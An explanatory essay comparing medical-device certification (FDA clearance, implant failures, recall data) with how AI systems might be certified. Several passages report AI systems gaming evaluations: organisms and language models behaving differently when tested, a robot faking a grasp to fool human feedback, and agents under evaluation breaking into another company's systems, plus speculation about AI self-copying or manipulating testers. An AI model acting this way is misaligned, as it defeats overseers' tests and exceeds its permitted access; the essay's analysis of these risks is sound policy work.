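Duration has two counterparts in AI. The first is how long a system keeps memories. An assistant that keeps them for a year can carry a mistake from one conversation into advice it gives months later. The second is total use across all users. If a tool makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 answers and gives a million answers a day, it makes about 1,000 dangerous errors a day. ISO's contact classes count only the days on which a device touches one patient, so an AI standard would need a separate measure of how many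 people rely on a system.

Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples. Like sterilisation, it happens after the supplier has finished and can change the product in ways that the supplier's evidence doesn't cover. According to Wang and colleagues, such changes vary so much that the same model can behave very differently on what looks like the same task. After fine-tuning, nobody can cleanly separate the supplier's contribution to a fault from the product maker's. A regulator would therefore learn less from a confidential file on the model, similar to a device master file, than from a file on silicone.

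The analogy fails most obviously when users give a system a new purpose by typing. A patient can't turn a skin electrode into a pacemaker lead, but a clerk can take a letter-writing chatbot out of its certified context by asking it one question about a drug dose. The maker could add a filter that refuses medical questions, but the certifier would then have to test the filter too, because good performance on letters wouldn't show how the system handles them. *World Models in Pieces* (2026), a theoretical paper on certifying general-purpose agents, finds that an agent's behaviour gives no guarantee of success outside the region the tests cover.

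Unlike silicone, an AI model can infer its situation, including whether it is being tested, and behave differently as a result. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) gives an early example from computer simulations of evolution. To stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, the researcher Charles Ofria measured each new mutant in an isolated test environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying there, while continuing to copy quickly outside it. Experimenters have since seen language models behave differently when they appear to recognise a test. Certifiers would therefore need tests that closely resemble real use, as well as monitoring after approval.

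Suppliers can also change a model remotely after a customer has certified a product that uses it, whereas a silicone supplier can't alter an implant already inside a patient. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts aircraft software, which stays frozen after certification, with AI systems that developers keep changing through retraining and new tools. A regulator could certify one version and require a new assessment when the supplier changes it. This would work only if suppliers kept old versions available, and it could delay urgent repairs.

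### The cost of testing every context

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Heidy Khlaaf, 2023) proposes defining an "operational design domain" for each AI system. The term comes from self-driving cars and means the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or a storm. Khlaaf argues that without such limits, general-purpose models have too many applications for anyone to evaluate their safety. She would require a separate risk assessment for each intended use, and points out that aviation has no standard way of approving a "generic" vehicle.

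A simple calculation gives an idea of the work involved. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a system fails less than 0.1% of the time in a given context. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The regulator needs enough trials that a system with a failure rate of 0.1% would have at most a 5% chance of passing by luck:

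0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

The system must pass all 2,995 trials. After even one failure, the regulator would need more trials to reach the same confidence.

Now suppose the system could serve eight user groups, perform twelve tasks, operate at five permission levels and work in six languages. That makes 8 × 12 × 5 × 6 = 2,880 contexts, which would require about 8.6 million trials. Testing each context with three lengths of memory would triple the number of trials to about 26 million. If the limit were one failure in a million, as in some safety engineering, the original 2,880 contexts would need about 8.6 billion trials.

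Computers can run millions of trials, but someone must also judge the results. A person who spent one minute on each of 8.6 million answers would need about 72 years at 2,000 hours a year. Another AI model could do the judging, but if developers trained it on similar data, it might miss the same errors, which is the common-mode problem again.

Testing so many contexts also produces more mistaken passes by chance. If the system failed exactly 0.1% of the time in every context, it would pass in about 144 of the 2,880. To keep the chance of even one mistaken pass below 5%, the regulator would need about 11,000 trials per context, or nearly 32 million in total.

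The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and represent real use. Khlaaf warns that software failures are systematic, whereas many hardware failures are random. A worn electrical part may fail at a measurable average rate, but a design fault in software causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. The trials must therefore be a random sample of the situations users will meet. Testers who put one dosing question in 2,995 slightly different ways would learn little about how the system answers other questions.

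The regulator must also decide what failure rate is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that AI companies are making this decision themselves. They describe how the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people, based on the everyday risks people accept. In their account, engineers can estimate such risks, but elected representatives and public bodies should decide which ones to accept.

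*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) likewise proposes that a public authority set the acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions. The developer would then use statistical tests to show that its system met the limit, and the certificate would state its scope and what would trigger a new assessment. The paper demonstrates this on an automatic emergency braking system, which has one narrow task, and leaves the governance of general-purpose models as an open problem.

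### Pooling contexts and sorting them by exposure

A regulator could save money by pooling many contexts and running 2,995 trials on the whole pool, but the average failure rate can be low even when one context is dangerous. Suppose the system fails 2% of the time in one context, which makes up 2% of the pool, and never fails in the others. About 60 of the trials would come from that context, and the pool would pass without a failure about 30% of the time.

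More trials would not solve this problem. The pool's failure rate is 0.04%, which is below the limit of 0.1%, so a very large test would show that the pool meets the standard. People in the bad context would still face 20 times the permitted rate. If they were patients whose nurses used the system in one particular language, the certificate would falsely reassure them. A regulator that pools contexts therefore needs separate limits for groups it has reason to worry about.

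Testing each factor separately would also take fewer trials, about 93,000 for the example's 31 options (eight user groups, twelve tasks, five permission levels and six languages). But it could miss harmful combinations. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) shows formally that two capabilities can together produce a third that neither provides alone. For example, a system that can read patient records and send email can leak the records.

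An AI standard could instead sort uses by exposure, as ISO does with its twelve contact classes. Five permission levels and three durations would give only 15 classes. Several proposals move in this direction. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) proposes more scrutiny for AI agents with riskier capabilities, and *Embodied AI* (2025) recommends different tests and thresholds for a robotic toy and a driverless limousine.

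An assessor would learn more from exposure classes about how much damage an error could do than about how often errors occur. In the example, each permission level covers 576 contexts. If the regulator spread 2,995 trials evenly across the contexts at one level, each would get about five, and a context with a 2% failure rate would pass all five about 90% of the time. Toxicologists can fill such gaps with established knowledge, but nobody has worked out which tasks, users and languages will cause trouble for an AI system at a given permission level.

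However, the regulator might not have to test all 2,880 contexts. Khlaaf rejects the assumption that approving a general-purpose model for one task requires evaluating it for every conceivable task. A hospital might apply for one task, one permission level, two user groups and two languages. That makes four contexts and about 12,000 trials, and the other 2,876 contexts would remain unapproved.

Certifying the chatbot for only four contexts makes testing practical but enforcement harder. The hospital must keep its staff within those contexts, even though the chatbot might answer questions from hundreds of others. Restricting the system's tools and users would help, since the hospital can control both. Its subject matter is harder to restrict, because that depends on filters and on the model following instructions.

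### Harm before deployment

Certification by context also assumes that the danger begins when people start using a product. Korzekwa, writing for the research group AI Impacts, calls this the product safety model. A developer builds a product, an evaluator tests it, and the developer then releases it or improves it. This works for cars, because a faulty brake line cannot hurt the public until the car is on the road.

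Korzekwa argues that the biocompatibility model fails for advanced AI because a system could cause serious harm during development. It might copy itself over the internet, exploit a security flaw or manipulate the people testing it. Product rules try to prevent harm by giving influence only to systems that have passed their tests, but a sufficiently capable AI might seek influence nobody had granted it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. A certificate for named uses would not have applied to those agents, because they were still being tested.

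The usual reply is to combine rules on use with rules on development. Korzekwa allows that an effective policy could include product safety rules alongside others. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) shows how safety engineers already combine the two. In industries such as nuclear power, a company prepares a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Engineers begin it at the start of development and maintain it until they take the system out of service.

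Feakins and colleagues criticise AI developers for concentrating on release. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and firing birds into it is only one of many checks. European medical device law covers the maker's quality system as well as the finished product. An AI regulator could require secure test environments and protection against model theft during development, then certify finished systems for named uses.

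Korzekwa's doubts about testing would remain. He gives the example of a simulated robot trained with human feedback to grasp an object. It learned instead to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. If evaluators can't tell whether an advanced system has learned the right behaviour, an extra test during development may mislead them in the same way. Isolating the system and restricting its access to the outside world depend less on predicting what it will do, though Korzekwa warns that a highly capable AI may be hard to contain.

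## Materials and implants that were safe in one use and harmful in another

Approval for a named use protects people only if the authority does not treat evidence from one use as proof of safety in another. The FDA has often accepted evidence from other uses for implants, and some patients needed further operations as a result. The best-known cases involve a slippery plastic, an all-metal hip and a surgical mesh.

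### PTFE in hips and jaws

Polytetrafluoroethylene (PTFE), which DuPont sold as Teflon, repels water and reacts with almost nothing. Surgeons use a porous, expanded form of it to replace blood vessels. The FDA has also approved expanded PTFE for building up the face, according to *Enhancing Facial Esthetics by Other Modalities*. The material does not rub hard against another surface in either use.

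In the late 1950s the English surgeon John Charnley chose PTFE for the socket of an artificial hip because he wanted a low-friction surface for the metal ball to turn in. Britain had no approval system for implants at the time, and the material's faults emerged only after about 300 patients had received it. *Materials for Hip Prostheses*, a review of wear in artificial hips, puts the rate of wear at 0.5 mm a month. The body attacked the debris, and large masses of material built up. To check that the particles were responsible, Charnley injected two samples of finely divided PTFE into his own thigh, which reacted strongly.

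Charnley's early artificial hips failed within a few years. In 1962 he switched to a tough form of polyethylene that wears far more slowly and, according to *Ultra-High Molecular Weight Polyethylene*, remains the standard material for artificial hip sockets. He corrected his own mistake, and no regulator was involved.

Two decades later the American company Vitek put PTFE into another moving joint. Its material, Proplast, dated from 1970. Manufacturers had coated orthopaedic implants with it, and surgeons used a later version in the face. Vitek proposed replacing the disc that cushions the jaw joint with an implant of Proplast and Teflon, which chewing would subject to strong shearing forces.

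The FDA cleared the jaw implant in 1983. By then, the most relevant evidence had already come from Charnley's hip patients. *Knee orthopedics as a template for the temporomandibular joint*, a review comparing treatments for the two joints, notes that the agency cleared the implant even though similar Teflon-based hip replacements had fragmented. Clearance let the company sell the implant without finding out whether the same thing would happen in the jaw.

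Vitek's jaw implants broke up, and the fragments set off severe inflammation. Because the jaw joint lies close to the brain, the damage in some patients extended through the skull. *The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act*, an account by the liability insurer Medmarc, describes searing pain and difficulty moving the jaw. By 1988 several patients had sued and the product was off the market. Hundreds more lawsuits followed, though the number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of injuries. By 1990 the FDA had rescinded the implants' clearance and issued a recall, and Vitek declared bankruptcy that year.

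PTFE was chemically the same in the face and the jaw, but the load in the jaw could grind it into powder. A material that the body tolerates as a solid piece can provoke a severe reaction as a powder.

### The DePuy ASR hip

The ASR, made by the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary DePuy, was a metal-on-metal hip implant. Williams uses metal-on-metal hips to show what the standard toxicity tests can miss.

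DePuy made two versions of its ASR metal hip implant: the ASR resurfacing system, which capped the top of the thigh bone, and the ASR XL, which replaced it. The company began selling the implant outside the United States in 2003. About 93,000 patients worldwide received one version or the other, roughly a third of them in the United States, according to New York Times reporting relayed in *Metal Hip Device Implant Sold in EU After Rejected in U.S* (Akre, 2012).

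Unlike the jaw implant, the ASR had the same purpose as its predecessors, to replace a damaged hip. Its design had changed, and the evidence for earlier designs was supposed to cover the new one.

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) uses FDA documents to trace how the ASR XL reached the US market. The paper reports that the FDA cleared the implant in July 2008 without a clinical study. Its chain of predicate devices went back more than five decades through 95 devices, including 52 different hip sockets and 15 different heads and sleeves.

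A manufacturer can claim equivalence to parts of earlier devices as well as to whole ones. A new hip may therefore combine a cup like one predecessor's with a head like another's, even if no patient has ever had the two together. Many of the predecessors were never assessed for safety and effectiveness, and some had gone out of use because they performed badly. Manufacturers can also cite a device that its maker voluntarily recalled, unless the FDA formally removed it from the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded.

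Metal-on-metal hips were class III devices, which Congress had meant to go through premarket approval. The law let older types of class III device, and new products equivalent to them, use clearance until the FDA either moved them to a lower class or required premarket approval applications. In 1990 Congress told the agency to set a schedule for making those decisions. In December 2012, 19 types of class III device could still reach the market through clearance.

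The Australian joint registry, which follows nearly every artificial joint in the country, reported a high rate of repeat surgery for the ASR XL in September 2008, two months after the clearance that Ardaugh and colleagues describe. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that surgeons had replaced about 13% of these hips within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements.

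Later Australian figures show how slowly the problem appeared. By 2020 the registry, AOANJRR, had recorded 1,118 hips that combined an ASR cup with DePuy's Summit stem. Surgeons had reoperated to replace parts of 510 of them. The table compares these hips with hips that paired the same stem with another DePuy cup, the Pinnacle.

| Cup used with the Summit stem | Hips | Revised within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years |
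|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, metal-on-metal | 1,118 | 1.2% | 6.5% | 20.1% |
| Pinnacle | 5,295 | 1.4% | 2.1% | 2.4% |

After one year the ASR looked as good as the Pinnacle. After five years its revision rate was about eight times the Pinnacle's, and after ten years it had reached 44.3%.

The FDA had let a closely related version of the ASR onto the market because it resembled older hips, but it looked at results in patients before turning down the resurfacing version. In August 2009 it sent DePuy a letter declining to approve that version, as the company confirmed in Johnson & Johnson's *Our Response to the New York Times* (2012). According to Meier (2012), in *Hip Device Phaseout Followed F.D.A. Data Request*, the agency described high concentrations of metal ions in some patients' blood as "concerning" and noted that the implant was doing somewhat worse abroad than the data had suggested.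 Within weeks, company executives decided to phase the hip out and sell the remaining stock for use in patients.

DePuy withdrew the ASR XL in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and recalled it worldwide in 2010. In May 2011 the FDA ordered all makers of metal-on-metal hips to study how their products were performing (Pew Charitable Trusts, *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*, 2012). By then more than half a million people in the United States had the devices, according to a study in The Lancet reported by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The study also found that failure rates rose by about 2% for each extra millimetre of head size. A reviewer comparing two hips on paper could easily consider a difference of a few millimetres minor.

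### Mesh from hernia repair to the pelvic floor

Surgeons have used mesh since the 1950s to close hernias, in which an organ or tissue pushes through a weak spot in the muscle wall. Most modern mesh is polypropylene, and some early products were polyester. In the 1970s gynaecologists began to implant hernia mesh through the abdomen to treat pelvic organ prolapse, in which the bladder, womb or bowel sags into the vagina. In the 1990s they started to place mesh through the vagina, both for prolapse and as a sling under the urethra for women who leaked urine when they coughed or moved.

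According to *The international discussion and the new regulations concerning transvaginal mesh implants*, surgeons regarded prolapse as a kind of hernia. Polypropylene had worked well in hernias and later in slings, so they began cutting hernia mesh to shape for prolapse repair. Manufacturers saw the demand and developed dedicated products, then kits with their own insertion tools. Off-label use had already created a market for these products before regulators cleared them.

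One of the first dedicated products was the ProteGen sling, cleared for Boston Scientific in 1996. It was woven polyester treated with collagen, and its predicate was Mersilene, a polyester hernia mesh that nobody had tested in the pelvic floor. *Erosion of woven polyester pubovaginal sling* (Kobashi, Dmochowski and colleagues, 1999) describes 34 women at five medical centres who needed the sling removed, on average eight months after the operation. In most of them it had worn through the wall of the vagina or urethra, and six had developed an abnormal passage between the two. Sixteen of the women were completely dry before the removal, but only seven afterwards.

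Boston Scientific recalled its ProteGen sling in early 1999. According to Mesh Medical Device News Desk's *ProteGen*, the stated reasons were that erosion and wounds reopening were more common than expected, and that the sling did "not appear to function as intended". But other manufacturers had already cited ProteGen as a predicate, and their clearances stood.

Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues (2017), in *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse*, traced 61 devices whose clearance ultimately depended on Mersilene and ProteGen. They found no clinical trial evidence in the submissions. They also identified the first randomised trial for each of 29 mesh products, and every trial was published after clearance, by a median of five years and in one case by 14. They warn that they probably missed some devices, particularly those no longer on sale.

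Manufacturers used laboratory and animal studies to show that a surgical mesh met its engineering specifications and was biocompatible, according to the FDA's 2011 safety review, *Urogynecologic Surgical Mesh*. *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* reports that the agency's 1999 guidance called for data on how much stretching and bursting force a mesh could withstand, but not on how it held up under repeated strain. Little was known at the time about the mechanics of the pelvic floor, so nobody could say what properties a good mesh would have.

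About one in ten women who had mesh placed through the vagina for prolapse had mesh erosion within a year, based on 110 studies with 11,785 patients. More than half of those with erosion from permanent synthetic mesh needed surgery to cut out the mesh, and some needed two or three further operations. Pain could continue even after removal.

Many women did benefit from mesh. *Surgical Updates in the Treatment of Pelvic Organ Prolapse* describes a randomised trial of 389 women with prolapse of the front vaginal wall. After a year, treatment had succeeded in 61% of those with mesh and 35% of those with a repair using their own tissue, although the mesh group had more bladder injuries and more bleeding. A 2016 review of several trials found that women with mesh had fewer repeat operations for prolapse but 2.4 times the risk of repeat surgery for any pelvic floor problem, mainly because 8% needed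 an operation for exposed mesh.

The FDA's response took more than a decade. In 2008 it warned doctors of complications but called them rare. In 2011 it stopped calling them rare, and in January 2012 it began ordering manufacturers to study their products in patients. Heneghan and colleagues examined 119 orders and found that manufacturers had avoided most of the studies, in 79 cases by no longer selling the device and in another 26 by changing its stated indication so that the order no longer applied. Only seven studies were recruiting patients in 2017, and none had reported results. For most of these implants, women who already had one would never get reliable information about its risks.

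In January 2016 the FDA moved mesh for transvaginal prolapse repair from class II to class III and began to require premarket approval. FDA's *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval for Surgical Mesh* (2016) reports that the agency had cleared more than 100 submissions for prolapse mesh by then. Manufacturers had until July 2018 to apply. The agency reviewed applications for three products, decided that the data did not give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and in April 2019 ordered the two manufacturers to stop selling them. FDA's *Urogynecologic Surgical Mesh Implants* confirms that no approved product for this use is now on sale in the United States.

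In 2021 and 2022 the FDA reported final study results showing that women with the three withdrawn products had done about as well after three years as women whose surgeons had used no mesh. The agency still considered the balance of benefits and risks unfavourable. Its advisers had said that mesh should work better than ordinary repair to be worth using, and mesh carries a risk of erosion that ordinary repair doesn't.

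The 2016 decision covered one use of mesh and no others. About 50 people who commented on the proposal asked the FDA to reclassify mesh for hernias, incontinence and other purposes too, and about 20 argued that polypropylene did not belong in the body at all. In FDA's *Reclassification of Surgical Mesh for Transvaginal Pelvic Organ Prolapse Repair* (2016), the agency replied that other uses were outside the order's scope, and that it would examine the polymer as part of each application for this particular one. The figures on erosion support treating the uses separately:

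| Use of mesh | Typical rate of erosion | Effect of the 2016 order |
|---|---|---|
| Prolapse repair through the vagina | About 10% within 12 months | Moved to class III |
| Prolapse repair through the abdomen | 4% within 23 months | None |
| Sling for urinary incontinence | About 2% at one year | None |

The comparison is rough because the patients and studies differed, but these results would still be hard to summarise in a single verdict on polypropylene.

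### How evidence moved between uses

Under ISO 10993-1, an evaluator has to justify applying existing data to the particular device and its contact with the body. Substantial equivalence makes it easier to apply evidence from one device to another. Once the FDA accepts that a new device resembles an old one, the new device is given the same standing as the old one, even if evidence never fully supported that standing.

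The broad meaning of "intended use" helped surgical mesh move from hernia repair to prolapse repair. The FDA defines surgical mesh as a screen that surgeons implant "to reinforce soft tissue or bone where weakness exists". Both a hernia and a prolapse fit this description, so the agency cleared prolapse mesh under its general classification for surgical mesh. Only the indication had changed on paper, but surgeons were now placing the mesh in a different part of the body, by a different route, and different forces acted on it there.

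The biocompatibility standard might not have prevented these harms. A hernia mesh and a prolapse mesh both touch internal tissue for more than 30 days, so they fall into the same ISO class, as do a Proplast implant in the cheek and one in the jaw joint. An evaluator who looked only at the class would find the same list of effects to assess for both devices in each pair. The evaluator would find the difference only by also asking what the intended use would do to the device. An AI regulator that sorted systems by their permissions would face a similar risk, because a chatbot that only gives advice has the same permissions whether it advises on grammar or on chemotherapy.

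Not every implant failure is of this kind. Charnley did not rely on a predicate. His PTFE sockets were a new idea that nobody had tested for long enough under load, and better laboratory wear tests might have exposed the fault. By the time Vitek's jaw implant was cleared, evidence about PTFE in a loaded joint existed, but the clearance did not depend on it.

Prolapse mesh was also mainly a failure of equivalence. Erosion commonly appeared within a year, so even a short clinical trial in the right patients would probably have detected it. ProteGen's faults took about eight months to appear. The test conditions were too different from those in the pelvic floor, so longer tests of the same kind would not have helped much.

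The FDA asked for no clinical study of the ASR hip, but the hip would probably have passed a one-year trial anyway, since its revision rate at that point was no worse than the Pinnacle's. Only a study of three years or more would have given a clear warning. Rita Redberg, a cardiologist and one of the three researchers who traced the ASR's ancestry, wants randomised trials for all high-risk devices. In UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), she points out that even premarket approval doesn't always require one. Trials long enough to catch failures like the ASR's would also delay good implants.

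Equivalence doesn't always lead to harm, either. A tension-free vaginal tape cleared in 1998 descended from ProteGen, and slings of this general type have done well. The FDA's advisers concluded in 2011 that trials lasting up to a year had established the safety and effectiveness of the standard designs, which succeeded in roughly 70 to 80% of women. ProteGen, which was recalled, thus had both good and bad descendants, and descent from it was almost no help in predicting which a device would be.

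Certificates for AI systems could accumulate in the same way. Suppose a company has a certificate for a system that drafts hospital letters, and describes its intended use as "summarising clinical information". It might cite that certificate to get approval for summarising drug charts, and then cite the second approval for a tool that suggests doses. Each step would look small. The regulator could prevent this by adopting ISO's newer equivalence rule, which requires the earlier product to have safety data for a relevant type of contact. For AI, that would mean evidence from the new task, with users and permissions like those in the new setting.

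### Case reports and rates

Histories like these are good evidence of how a device can fail. Charnley's crude experiment on his own thigh helped to establish that PTFE particles cause inflammation. The ASR's history shows that a hip can reach patients through a chain of 95 predecessors without a clinical study. Neither case shows how often devices fail after moving to a new use, because researchers study the failures far more closely than the many products that moved without trouble. Ardaugh and colleagues did not compare the ASR with successful hips, some of which may have equally long and complicated chains of predecessors.

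The report on ProteGen has a similar gap. Kobashi and colleagues counted 34 women who had their slings removed, but not how many women had received one at the five centres. A total of 100 would mean a disastrous removal rate of 34%, while a total of 5,000 would put the rate below 1%, although some women would have gone elsewhere for treatment and not been counted.

Counting complaints to the regulator doesn't solve the problem. The FDA received 1,503 reports about prolapse mesh from 2008 to 2010, more than five times as many as in the previous three years. The agency listed several possible reasons for the increase, including more operations, more products, greater awareness after its own warning and more actual harm, and said it was difficult to tell them apart.

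The number of reports was also much too low. By industry estimates, surgeons performed about 300,000 prolapse operations in the United States in 2010. A third used mesh, and in three quarters of those, or about 75,000, the surgeon inserted it through the vagina. If 10% of these women had erosion within a year, one year's operations would lead to 7,500 cases. The FDA received a fifth as many reports over three years, for complications of every kind.

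Registries do much better because they count operations as well as failures. The Australian registry could detect the ASR hip's problems by comparing it with other hip implants in the same country. Heneghan and colleagues recommend a public register of implants that would link each device to the evidence behind it. An AI regulator would need a similar register, since a list of chatbot mistakes is of limited use without a count of how many people asked for the same kind of help and received a good answer.

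### What happened to the suppliers

When Vitek went bankrupt, its patients sued DuPont. DuPont had supplied less than $100 worth of Teflon resin and was named in 651 lawsuits, according to Bexis (2008), on a blog by lawyers who defend drug and device companies. Medmarc reports that DuPont spent $8 million a year for five years on its defence. DuPont stopped supplying materials for medical implants in 1994 because the profits did not justify the legal costs.

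Other suppliers were also leaving the implant market. Implants used tiny quantities of materials that mostly went into ordinary products, so a supplier lost little by refusing to sell to device makers. The U.S. Congress noted in the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* that courts had very rarely held suppliers liable, but fear of the cost of lawsuits was enough to drive them out. Foreign suppliers were also refusing to sell, and Congress worried that patients would lose access to life-saving devices.

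The Act protects companies that supply raw materials or parts for implants. A supplier is generally liable for a patient's injury only if one of these is true:

- it also made the implant, in the sense that it had to register with the FDA as the manufacturer
- it also sold the implant after the manufacturer's first sale
- its material failed to meet the contract or an agreed specification, and this caused the injury

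The specifications include any that the supplier has published or placed in a device master file it maintains. A company that files detailed data with the FDA therefore keeps its protection but must supply what it described.

Courts can dismiss claims against protected suppliers early, before most of the expensive exchange of documents. But after a final judgment against the manufacturer, a court can bring a dismissed supplier back into the case if it finds that the supplier's negligence or deliberate wrongdoing helped cause the injury. The patient must also show that the remaining defendants are unlikely to pay the full damages. Congress excluded claims over the silicone in gel breast implants, but stated that the exclusion was not a judgment on whether silicone was harmful.

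The Act suggests one way to divide responsibility for products built on general-purpose AI models. The supplier would be responsible for whether the model matched its published description, and a company that turned the model into a dosing tool would be responsible for whether the tool was safe on a hospital ward. A supplier that sold its own chatbot directly to hospitals would count as the chatbot's manufacturer and get no special protection.

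How well this would work depends on the specification. A resin supplier can state the purity and molecular weight of its product, and a laboratory can check them. An AI developer can publish test scores, but a model could match them all and still give dangerous advice in a setting the tests didn't cover. If the law made suppliers liable only for breaking their own specifications, some would have reason to promise very little.

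Suppliers of AI models also tend to have more control than DuPont did. DuPont could not see or change what happened to its resin inside a patient. A developer that runs its model on its own servers may be able to detect a dangerous pattern of use, change the model or cut off a customer, which is a reason to give it some continuing duties. That reason is weaker for developers that release a model for anyone to download, since they lose most of that control.

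Congress acted because suppliers were already leaving and device makers could not easily replace them. A legislature considering similar protection for AI developers would need evidence that the developers would otherwise refuse to sell for medical or other risky uses. It would also have to decide who compensates people when the company that built the final product has no money. Under the 1998 Act, a patient must win a judgment against the manufacturer before bringing a negligent supplier back into the case, and the manufacturer may be bankrupt, as Vitek was.

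## What recall statistics show about clearance, including cleared AI devices

Recall records give a better idea of how often cleared devices go wrong than the histories of single implants, because they cover thousands of products. William Maisel, a physician who analysed recalls of cleared devices from 2003 to 2009, defines a recall as an action to deal with a problem that puts a device in breach of FDA law. The manufacturer may withdraw the device, repair it, update its software or rewrite the instructions. The FDA sorts recalls into three classes by how much harm the fault could do. Class I recalls are the most serious, although class I devices are the least risky. Researchers pay most attention to class I recalls, also called serious recalls, in which the fault could well kill or badly injure someone.

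### Recalls by route to market

In *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) examined the 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 of devices that the FDA thought could cause serious health problems or death. Eighty of the devices (71%) had reached the market through clearance and 21 (19%) through premarket approval. Eight (7%) were exempt from review. They concluded that the system needed reform.

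The 71% is a share of recalls, so it cannot show whether a cleared device is more likely than an approved one to be recalled. About 99% of devices come through clearance, so cleared devices would account for about 99% of the serious recalls if the route made no difference. Their actual share was well below that, while approved devices made up about 1% of products and 19% of the serious recalls.

*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) provides the missing total needed to calculate a recall rate. It lists every device that the FDA cleared or approved from 2008 to 2017 and follows them all to the end of 2019.

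| | Cleared | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| At least one recall by the end of 2019 | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| At least one serious recall by the end of 2019 | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Estimated chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Estimated chance of a serious recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

Dubin and colleagues found that, after allowing for time on the market, approved devices had 2.7 times the recall rate of cleared ones and 7.3 times the rate of serious recalls, the reverse of what they had expected.

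This doesn't mean that clinical trials make devices worse. Premarket approval covers products such as pacemakers, and clearance covers products such as powered wheelchairs, so a fault in an approved device is more likely to be dangerous. The FDA also watches approved devices more closely. A study of approved high-risk devices by Mooghali and colleagues, reported by RAPS, found serious recalls in 40.0% of devices whose makers had to run further studies after approval, and in 22.6% of the rest. The FDA may have chosen riskier devices for further study, or the studies may have uncovered faults that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

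Earlier researchers had estimated that cleared devices were between two and nearly twelve times as likely to be recalled as approved ones. Much of the disagreement comes from what counts as one device. When a manufacturer makes a significant change to a cleared device, it needs a new clearance, and the changed version enters the FDA's database as a new device with no recalls. For a change to an approved device, the manufacturer files a supplement instead, and any later recall goes on the record of the original device, which can have dozens of supplements.

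Dubin and colleagues counted only original approvals, which gave them 310 approved devices in ten years. An earlier team, which probably included supplements, counted nearly 6,000 in nine years. The chance of a serious recall for an approved device is about 6% by the first count and 0.45% by the second. Counting only originals follows the FDA's own practice, but it makes approved devices look worse because it attributes the recalls of all later versions to the original device.

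To find out whether clearance makes a given device more dangerous, researchers would need pairs of similar devices, one cleared and one approved, and such pairs are rare. The two versions of the ASR hip came close, with one cleared and the other refused approval.

At Dubin's rates, about 25 of the 2,825 devices that the FDA clears in an average year would have a serious recall within nine years, compared with about two of the 31 that it approves. A regulator trying to prevent as many serious recalls as possible would therefore still have reason to examine clearance closely, despite its lower recall rate.

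### Predicates with recalls of their own

A manufacturer can usually still cite a recalled device as a predicate. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined 156 cleared devices that had serious recalls between 2017 and 2021, and identified predicates for 127. Of those 127 devices, 56 (44%) had a predicate with a serious recall of its own.

The recalled devices had also served as predicates for 265 later devices, which the team compared with devices descended from a matched set of predicates. Devices whose predicates had serious recalls were 6.4 times as likely to have a serious recall themselves (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

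A new device can inherit a fault by copying its predicate's design. But a device and its predicate are also usually of the same kind, and some kinds are more prone to serious recalls. They often come from the same company too, with the same factory and reporting habits. The matched comparison should remove some of the effect of these shared traits, but probably not all of it. The sixfold figure is therefore good evidence that a recalled predicate is a warning sign, but weaker evidence that the predicate caused the later recall.

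*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart, Sen and colleagues, 2023) examines 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared from 2003 to 2018, rather than starting from failures. The researchers used a text-searching program to find the devices' predicates. By the end of 2020, 11.4% had had a recall in one of the two more serious classes. The probability of such a recall was 9.3 percentage points higher for devices that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls than for devices whose predicates had none. Only 0.8% of devices cited that many, so a ban on doing so would affect few applications and prevent a small fraction of recalls.

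Devices cleared with more predicates also had more recalls. This fits the worry about hip implants cleared by comparing their parts with those of several earlier devices, although complicated devices may simply need more predicates. However, devices whose newest predicate was older had slightly fewer recalls. A long chain of comparisons can hide a lack of evidence, as it did with the ASR, but an old predicate may also have stayed in use because it works.

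### The Institute of Medicine report and later reforms

A committee of the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government, reviewed 35 years of clearance in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). It found that Congress had meant clearance as a temporary measure to help the FDA classify every device on the market in 1976, and that later laws and administrative changes had narrowed what reviewers could consider and what evidence they could demand.

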